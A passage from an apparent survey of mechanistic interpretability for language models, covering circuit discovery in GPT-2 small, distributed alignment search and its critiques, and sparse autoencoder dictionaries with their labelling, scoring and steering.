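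In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If they change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The edges that remain are the circuit. The result depends on both the threshold and the order of deletion. If two edges carry the same signal, ACDC can delete the first one it reaches and then has to keep the second.

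Newer methods change the search rule. *MechRL* (2026) trains a single policy to prune GPT-2 small, and the policy finds faithful circuits for twelve behaviours and for one more that was not in its training. But all these algorithms return only a list of parts and connections, so someone still has to work out what each part does.

### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

Wang and colleagues traced the most studied circuit in a language model by hand. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. To corrupt the prompts, the researchers kept the sentence structure but used three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice.

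Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first patching the direct path from each head to the logits. Patching three heads, in layers 9 and 10 of a model with layers numbered 0 to 11, caused large drops in the logit difference. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check that the heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name by the matrices that determine a head's output, then converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads Name Movers.

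The researchers next asked why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". By patching the paths into the Name Movers' queries, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). These attend from the last word to the second "John". When the researchers patched them, the Name Movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-Inhibition Heads pass on two signals, the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position matters more.

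Wang and colleagues traced the position signal one step further back, to heads that act at the second "John". Patching in outputs with a different position caused a drop at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Changing the name but not the position caused less than 8% of that drop. So these heads mostly pass on a pointer to where the name first appeared, rather than the name itself.

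| Type of head | Acts at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | "went" | First "John" | Copies information about "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate Token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal, using the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | Last word | Second "John" | Turns the Name Movers away from "John" |
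| Name Mover | Last word | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | Last word | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | Last word | Varies | Copies the name if the Name Movers are ablated |

The algorithm finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. The circuit has 26 attention heads and makes up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

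Wang and colleagues checked the circuit against three criteria. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model and C the circuit. To measure F for C, they replaced everything outside C with its average over the three-name sentences.

Faithfulness requires the gap between the model's score and the circuit's score, |F(M) − F(C)|, to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score. This test is weak by itself, because a smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers had a gap of only 0.1, even though those heads affect the output.

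Completeness is harder to satisfy. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either copy is enough, one copy alone passes the faithfulness test. The completeness test removes a set of heads K from both the circuit and the model, and requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every K. If K is the copy that the researchers found, the circuit fails but the model still works, which shows that the circuit is missing something. For the full circuit, the gap was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a greedy search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and most of the sets found by the search had no obvious interpretation.

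The minimality test checks whether every head v belongs in the circuit C. A head passes if there is some set K for which removing v as well as K changes F, measured by |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|. Every head passed, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding another mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this effect without the circuit. They also left the MLPs unexplained, although ablating every MLP after the first makes the model fail at the task.

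### Matching a network to an algorithm

The three-step algorithm above is a human summary of what 26 heads do. Causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network implements such an algorithm. It treats the algorithm as a small causal model with internal variables, and assigns each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable always gives the same output as intervening on the part assigned to it.

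For the agreement sentence, one candidate algorithm has a single internal variable, the number of the subject, which determines the verb. A researcher can test it with a base prompt, "The key to the cabinets", and a source prompt, "The keys to the cabinet". If the algorithm runs on the base prompt with the variable set to its value from the source prompt, it outputs "are". The researcher then performs an interchange intervention, which patches the corresponding activations from the source prompt into the network's run on the base prompt, and checks whether the network also outputs "are". A rival algorithm that tracks the number of the most recent noun would output "is" after the same kind of swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the candidate algorithm give the same output.

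Patching whole neurons isn't enough for this test, because a variable may lie along a direction that many neurons share. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. It has two hidden units,

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

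and outputs "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. Now take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, and try to change p alone by patching h1. The patched units are 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false", though it should now output "true". But the hidden units are just (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back, swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the output is "true".

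Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. In the simplest case it looks for one direction v, of length one, and patches only the part of the activation that lies along it:

patched = base + (v·source − v·base) v

In distributed alignment search (DAS), gradient descent adjusts the direction v until the network's outputs after the patch match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. Unlike a probe, which searches for a direction that predicts a label, DAS searches for one that has the right effect when someone changes it. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version that also learns how many dimensions a variable needs.

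Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The natural algorithm first tests each pair for equality. DAS aligned this algorithm with the network's first layer at 100% accuracy, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 60%. For an alternative algorithm that only stores the first object, accuracy stayed near chance (50%). These accuracies were measured on the same examples used to learn the rotation, so they could be somewhat too high.

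A second experiment shows that a perfect score can be misleading. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, DAS found what looked like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second rotation split this apparent variable almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the network could have been storing both words there and comparing them later.

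Hewitt and Liang's worry about powerful probes also applies here. The methods above restrict the search to rotations, which assumes that variables lie along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a search without this restriction can align any network with any algorithm for the task it solves. In practice, their nonlinear maps aligned an indirect-object algorithm with randomly initialised language models at 100% accuracy, while linear maps came close to perfect alignment only after the model was trained. So a good DAS result is evidence about the model only to the extent that the model encodes the variable linearly.

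### Scores that change with the ablation

Miller and colleagues re-examined the indirect-object circuit and found that its 87% score depends on seemingly minor details of the ablation method. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges instead, at the same token positions, gave a median score well over 100%. Using values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

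The circuit's score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing its logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives (3 + 0.5)/(4 + 0.1), or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. So the circuit matches the model well on average but not on many individual prompts.

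One reply is that some of these choices define the question. Replacing activations with their averages over three-name sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to select the name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit has to supply it too. Miller and colleagues confirmed this on tiny transformers whose weights came from a known program. In one of them, an edge carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. A circuit needs that edge under zero ablation, but not when the replacement activations come from another input. Earlier work had evaluated three search algorithms with zero ablation, although they searched using activations from other inputs, and had found that they performed poorly. When evaluated with activations from other inputs, all three recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

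That is a good answer for the choice of replacement value, but it doesn't justify testing a looser version of the circuit than the one described. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared tests that keep only a circuit's own edges with tests that keep every edge leaving its nodes. The looser test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that a circuit stays faithful across a continuous range of replacement values, which is much stricter than trying one or two.

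### Components that compensate for ablated ones

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the Backup Name Movers took over. An analyst who judged importance by ablation alone would have concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups arose from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors spare capacity.

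McGrath and colleagues found the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. They ablated one layer at a time while the model completed factual statements, and compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit changes after the ablation, including the later layers' responses. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation should also harm later layers that depend on the missing output. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution, and late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

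Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single heads, several model families and ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They found that the amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the contribution that ablation removed. Perhaps 30% of it came from the rescaling step before the logits. Ablating a head tends to shorten the final vector. The model divides this vector by a number proportional to its length, so the remaining contributions get larger.

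Self-repair is a serious problem for any method, including automated ones, that ranks parts by the damage their removal does. But circuits can still be found. Path patching to the logits picked out the Name Movers because it measures direct effects, and the completeness test is designed to expose backups. The repair is also usually partial, as McGrath and colleagues note, so ablation still gives some signal. More fundamentally, the parts that produced an output can differ from the parts the model could not do without, and a circuit diagram should make clear which it shows.

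### Patching through a dormant pathway

The third criticism concerns methods like DAS that search for a direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching along a direction can change the output in the expected way even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is

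0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

The signal travels through h3. The unit h1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit h2 could affect the output, but it is always 0.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, so the patch works perfectly even though it leaves h3 unchanged. Because the direction combines h1 and h2, the difference in h1 between the two inputs also activates h2.

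Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the position signal of the indirect-object circuit in the MLP of layer 8 and in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how far each patch reduced the logit difference between the two names. A reduction above 100% means that the patch reverses the model's preference on average.

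| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching the full activation has no useful effect. Patching a single direction appears to work, but most of the effect disappears when the direction's causally inert component is removed. In the residual stream, all three patches work. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual-stream direction is real and the MLP direction is an illusion.

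Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They applied the test to h3 in the copying network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine. With h3's inert part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 rather than 5, so h3 would count as an illusion too. They also argue that DAS never succeeded in the MLP, because the patch there changed the model's answer in about 4% of cases, compared with 70% in the residual stream in their own replication. They object that the direction in a further experiment on factual recall was fitted to a single pair of facts and never tested on others.

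Wu and colleagues are right that removing the inert part can lead us to reject a good direction, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the pathways in the copying network is artificial, since a rotation of the hidden units would swap them. But the 4% figure isn't conclusive. Several components often share a signal, so one that reliably shifts the logits halfway would matter even if it rarely changed the answer alone. The comparison with the whole MLP seems more useful. If a direction has a large effect and the component that contains it has none, the patch may have created a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

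### Different circuits from the same search

Researchers used to speak of "the" circuit for a task. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether repeated searches find the same circuit. They ran ACDC on a sequence-copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Some prompts used common tokens and others rare ones. Three runs in each condition gave 75 circuits.

The models seemed to handle rare and common tokens similarly, even though the circuits found for them looked different. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs in the same condition returned different edges. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave the same pattern. To check that their method could detect a real difference,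 the researchers trained small transformers that used separate components for two rules, and the method detected the separation.

So if two searches return different circuits for "The keys to the cabinet", the difference is weak evidence of two mechanisms. Proofs from toy models that several circuits can satisfy the same criteria also support this conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit on the other's prompts and keeping the edges that recur in most runs. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* takes a similar approach and also compares its circuits with randomly chosen edges.

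Their circuits also use whole heads and MLPs as the smallest units, so they could miss a difference between two features inside one component. Circuits built from a dictionary's latents are an attempt to distinguish such features.

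## Dictionary learning as a way to find features without labels

Probing and circuit analysis both start from a hypothesis. A prober has to name a concept, and a circuit analyst has to pick a behaviour and write pairs of prompts that isolate it. This is easy for "The keys to the cabinet" because grammarians had already described subject–verb agreement. But a language model may also represent properties that nobody has thought to test for, and a circuit of whole attention heads doesn't reveal them either. Patching can show that a head's output depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, but not what else the output contains, because the two prompts differ only in that respect.

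Researchers who use dictionary learning try to learn the dictionary entries first, from the activations alone, and then work out what each one means. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme. It also responds to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. A researcher using probes might have thought to test for "typos" or "Python code", but probably not for this category.

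Reading neurons one at a time can also miss features that dictionary learning finds. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. They then looked for neurons with any Arabic script among their 20 strongest examples and found only one, with a single such example. The latent's direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of them with a coefficient of at least 0.1.

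### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of latent values f, most of them zero, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation of x. In Bricken and colleagues' version,

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

where the matrices W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d are all learned. Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent, so the second line says that x̂ equals b_d + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …, the sum that the linear representation hypothesis predicts. Training minimises the average, over millions or billions of activations, of

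‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + f3 + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, discourages having many latents active, and λ sets the trade-off between the two. The directions need a fixed length. Otherwise, training could halve every latent value and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without changing x̂. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, simplify the design by tying the weights, which means using the same directions to detect features and to reconstruct the input.

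Mathematicians have more powerful algorithms for this problem, and Bricken and colleagues tried several. They chose the autoencoder partly because it can be trained on billions of examples and partly because its encoder has much the same form as one of the model's MLP layers, so it should not recover features that the model itself can't extract.

### A worked encoding

The three directions from the earlier example, d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−1/2, √3/2) and d3 = (−1/2, −√3/2), make a small dictionary. With tied weights and no constants, the latent values equal the readings in that example, and the rebuilt activation is the sum of the directions weighted by those values.

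| Activation | Dot products | Latent values | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·d1 = (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| d1 + d2 = (0.50, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |

The dictionary rebuilds the first activation exactly. For the second, the two correct latents are again at half strength, so the dictionary rebuilds only half of the vector. The squared error is 0.25 and the squared length of the activation is 1, so a score based on squared error would be 75%.

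Untying the weights helps only a little. If the encoder detects feature 1 with the vector (1, 0.58) instead of (1, 0), it gives the correct value of 1 for both d1 and d1 + d2, but it gives 0 for d1 + d3, where the tied encoder gave 0.5. To be right in every case, the detecting vector would need to have a dot product of zero with both d2 and d3, and the only vector in the plane that does is the zero vector.

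So the encoder also needs sparse features. Suppose the three features are active independently of each other. If each is active 5% of the time, then when one is active, at least one of the others is also active in about 10% of cases. If each is active half the time, this rises to 75%.

Training also uses sparsity to choose between dictionaries. When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, the same activation can be written in many ways. A dictionary with a fourth direction along d1 + d2 could describe the second activation with a single latent at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. The correct description, with both features at strength 1, has a penalty of 2λ. If features 1 and 2 nearly always occurred together, this difference could lead training to merge them. The penalty favours separate latents only for features that often appear separately in the data.

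### Shrinkage, dead latents and newer designs

The L1 penalty also makes the values of correctly active latents too small, an effect called shrinkage. If the activation is again 2·d1 and the first latent has the value c, the loss is (2 − c)² + λc, which is smallest at c = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, c is 1.8 rather than 2, even though nothing interferes with the feature. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured shrinkage by keeping the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and searching for the latent values that rebuilt the activations best. For ReLU autoencoders, these values were on average larger than the ones the encoder had given.

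Their solution was to drop the penalty. A TopK autoencoder computes

f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d))

which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and its main loss is just the squared error. The search for better values then showed no upward bias. TopK also lets researchers choose the number of active latents directly instead of adjusting λ until it comes out right. The drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, however much or little there is to represent, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not optimal.

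Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, let the number vary by giving each latent its own learned threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

A threshold addresses a weakness of the ReLU. When a feature is absent, the encoder often computes a small positive number, which a ReLU does not set to zero. Suppose the encoder computes up to 0.3 for absent features and 1 for a present one. A ReLU can remove the false positives only if the encoder subtracts 0.3 from everything, which also lowers the present feature's value to 0.7. A threshold of 0.3 sets the false positives to zero and leaves the present feature's value at 1.

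Rajamanoharan and colleagues also replaced the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active latents, known as L0. This doesn't penalise latents for activating strongly, but it is awkward to train because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the loss on a single activation unchanged, so there is no gradient. The average loss over many activations changes smoothly, and they estimate its gradient from the cases very close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU dictionaries with about 131,000 latents rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK dictionaries with the same number of active latents. Five human raters found the latents about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the method a mild improvement.

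Dead latents, which never activate, are a separate problem. They get no gradient from the reconstruction error, so they stay useless. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Bricken and colleagues had periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the dictionary reconstructed poorly. Gao and colleagues instead started training with tied weights and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live latents miss. In their largest dictionary, only 7% of latents were dead at the end of training.

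### Writing and scoring labels

Dictionary learning produces unlabeled directions. To label a latent by hand, a researcher reads texts on which it is active, describes what they have in common and checks the description against more texts. The texts should include some that activate the latent only weakly, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when a researcher reads only their strongest examples. In a study by Bricken and colleagues, one author rated 162 latents and neurons across the whole range of activation strengths, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median score for latents was 12, and any score above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

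Nobody can do this for a whole dictionary. *DECODE* (2026) puts the typical size at 16,384 to 262,144 latents. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the usual automated procedure:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active.
2. Show a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask it for a short description.
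3. Give the description and some new excerpts to a second model, the scorer, and measure how well it predicts where the latent is active.

In the original form of the third step, simulation, the scorer predicts a strength for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths. Paulo and colleagues added cheaper tests. In detection, the scorer decides whether a whole excerpt activates the latent, and in fuzzing, whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the ones that activate it. They estimated that labelling a million latents would cost about $200, and that checking the labels would cost about $6,800 by fuzzing and at least $36,000 by simulation. On 81 labels that people had also rated, fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection).

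A label can score well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word 'stop'" covers every active case, so it has perfect recall, but it also wrongly predicts activity on "bus stop", so its precision is poor. A test that consists mostly of active excerpts and random text will hardly detect this error, since random text seldom contains the word. The examples chosen in the second step also affect the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be too narrow, and that sampling from the whole range can make them too broad.

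The test excerpts can also reveal the answer without the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing dictionaries. In 91% of the active excerpts, the strongest activation was on the middle token, because the software had centered the excerpt on it. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens had been marked, but a rule based only on the number of marks, which is less sensitive to the reconstruction, reached 0.969.

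The language models may not have used this shortcut. In the few cases where the position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely followed it. Chen also tested labels on ordinary text cut at random places, where the shortcut doesn't work. One scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 using the real labels and at 0.013 using shuffled labels. So the labels contain information, but a score is hard to interpret without a comparison like this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did a related test and found that even a randomly initialised dictionary gets label scores clearly above zero, though much lower than those of trained dictionaries.

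Recent labelling methods are stricter. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models each write labels and test the other's on articles that neither used when writing. The test includes texts on which the latent is inactive but a similar latent is active, which should catch labels like "stop". Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, use an agent that proposes competing labels and writes prompts to distinguish between them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to filter out latents with labels as vague as "things" or "important words". Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace free English with a structured language for describing patterns. The resulting labels are as accurate as those in free English, but shorter and more consistent.

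### Steering as a test of the label

All these scores concern the texts that activate a latent. Steering tests what the latent does to the output. A researcher changes its value from f to f′ and adds the difference to the activation:

x′ = x + (f′ − f)·d

where d is the latent's direction. Everything else in x stays as it was, including the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Setting f′ to zero ablates the latent, and setting it to a high value, often called clamping, shows what the model does when the latent is strongly active.

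Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. When they clamped a latent for code errors to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a program without bugs. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum, the model gave the output that a buggy program would have produced without the bug. Another latent is active on functions that add numbers. When they clamped it to five times its maximum, the model treated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as addition and gave 3 as its output.

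These are good tests because dictionaries are trained only on activations, not on their effect on the output, and the labels came from texts that activated the latents without steering. If a latent reflected only a pattern in the text that the model ignores, we would not expect steering to produce the matching behaviour. Bricken and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger sample. They gave a language model a label written from activating texts and asked it whether the latent makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

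But clamping a latent to ten times its maximum puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces, so it shows that the direction can cause a behaviour but not that it normally does. Ablation on ordinary text is closer to normal operation. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent from Arabic passages, the model predicted the Arabic tokens less well, and the effect was larger where the latent had been more active.

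A latent can also need one label for the texts that activate it and another for the outputs it promotes. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. In their tests, latents whose labels scored badly on activating texts were on average slightly easier to describe by their effects. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had an agent write and test both kinds of label for latents in Gemma 2 2B. Where both labels were reliable, they differed in meaning for 70.7% of the latents. Many of these labels may differ without contradicting each other, since a latent that responds to cats and promotes words like "cute" would count as a difference. But a single label for such a latent would leave out either what activates it or what it promotes. The agent used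 about 760,000 tokens per latent, which is a lot of computation.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Four studies from 2023 and 2024 established the method.

| Study | Model and activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer, MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, mainly the residual stream | Twice the stream's dimensions in the main comparison |
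| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small and GPT-4, residual stream | Up to 16 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle of the residual stream | About 1, 4 and 34 million |

Bricken and colleagues showed that the method could work. When they replaced the MLP's activations with their main dictionary's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, and with their largest dictionary it kept 94.5%. As a control, they trained a second transformer from a different random start and found that it had its own Arabic latent, whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the original Arabic latent. In another control, they shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a dictionary on the result. They got many latents for single tokens but could make little sense of the others, so the interpretable latents don't come from the text alone.

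Cunningham and colleagues applied dictionary learning to models with several layers. By simulation score, their latents were far more interpretable than single dimensions of the stream, random directions, or the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). This advantage shrank in deeper layers and had almost disappeared by the last. Scores for individual labels varied widely, and the first five in one dictionary ranged from −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object" to 0.57. When the researchers intervened on the indirect-object task, they needed to change fewer latents than PCA directions to bring the model's predictions close to those for a different name.

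Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. The rebuilt activations preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance relative to setting the residual stream to zero, but zeroing the stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. They also made a more informative comparison with other language models, and found that GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. To test for specific features, they listed 61 concepts that a good dictionary should contain and looked for the single latent that best predicted each. The matches improved during training, although the training used no labels. However, they reported that many randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

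Templeton and colleagues found latents that respond to the same thing in several languages and even in images, although they had trained the dictionaries only on text. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. But 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, which left about 12 million. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it occurred in the text. They estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The model may still represent a rare concept through a combination of more common ones. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New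 York City.

None of these studies could compare its latents with a known list of what the model represents, but board games come close to providing one. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 dictionaries on the Othello model that Li and colleagues had probed, and as many on a similar chess model. Some chess latents matched properties of the board with a precision above 0.95. One was active when the player about to move had a knight on f3, and another when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board. They graded each dictionary by finding the latent that best detected each property on a list, then averaging the results. As they admit, the list depends on what researchers expect to find, so unexpected latents don't raise the score, even though finding them is the reason for learning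 a dictionary.

### Dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

Training a full set of dictionaries for a large model is still expensive, and researchers now often download dictionaries instead. Gemma Scope, from 2024, covers every layer and sublayer of the Gemma 2 models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as the first large open collection. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides 14 groups of dictionaries for seven Qwen models, with one dictionary for every layer. Each is a TopK autoencoder with roughly 32,000 to 128,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. Templeton and colleagues tried far more latents, 34 million, but their dictionaries covered only one layer.

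Recent papers still use the older designs. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, including one with 16,384 latents from layer 25 of Llama 3 8B, to predict how well a model's training in one domain will carry over to others. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trains TopK dictionaries on two small Qwen3 models, with 192 latents active per token, and steers latents to make the models reason step by step. Such work uses dictionaries for prediction or control, which can succeed even if some of the labels are wrong.

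### What a labelled latent establishes

Suppose a dictionary trained on a middle layer has a latent that is active at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet", and a language model labels it "between a plural subject and its verb". Suppose also that the label predicts when the latent is active in new sentences, that the latent is inactive on "The key to the cabinets", and that clamping it makes "are" more likely after a singular subject. We would then know that a certain direction recurs in the model's activations and can affect the verb, and we would have a tested description of when it appears.

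We would not know that the model used it to choose "are" in this sentence. Other latents or heads might have determined the choice, and a highly active latent can have little effect. Templeton and colleagues, for example, had the model complete a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The two latents whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" represented a wish to be alone and sadness. But the three most active latents, excluding those for the start of the text, included one for the "be" in "want to be" and one for the word "alone", which were less useful for understanding the prediction.

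A latent's label, like a successful probe, does not show which earlier components produced the information or which later ones use it. A second training run may also fail to find the same latent, and every dictionary leaves part of the activation unexplained. To establish a latent's role in a computation, researchers have to connect it to latents in earlier and later layers. Many do this with transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input.

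## Building circuits out of dictionary features

A labelled latent describes a state of the model but doesn't explain the steps of its computation. Circuits of attention heads or neurons describe these steps, but their parts are hard to interpret because one head or neuron can carry several unrelated kinds of information. A circuit built from dictionary latents has parts that a person can label, and interventions show which latents affect the output and how they connect.

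### Latents and errors as nodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such circuits for subject–verb agreement in two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They had dictionaries for the attention layers, the MLPs and the residual stream. At each of these places, the activation is

x = b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + ε

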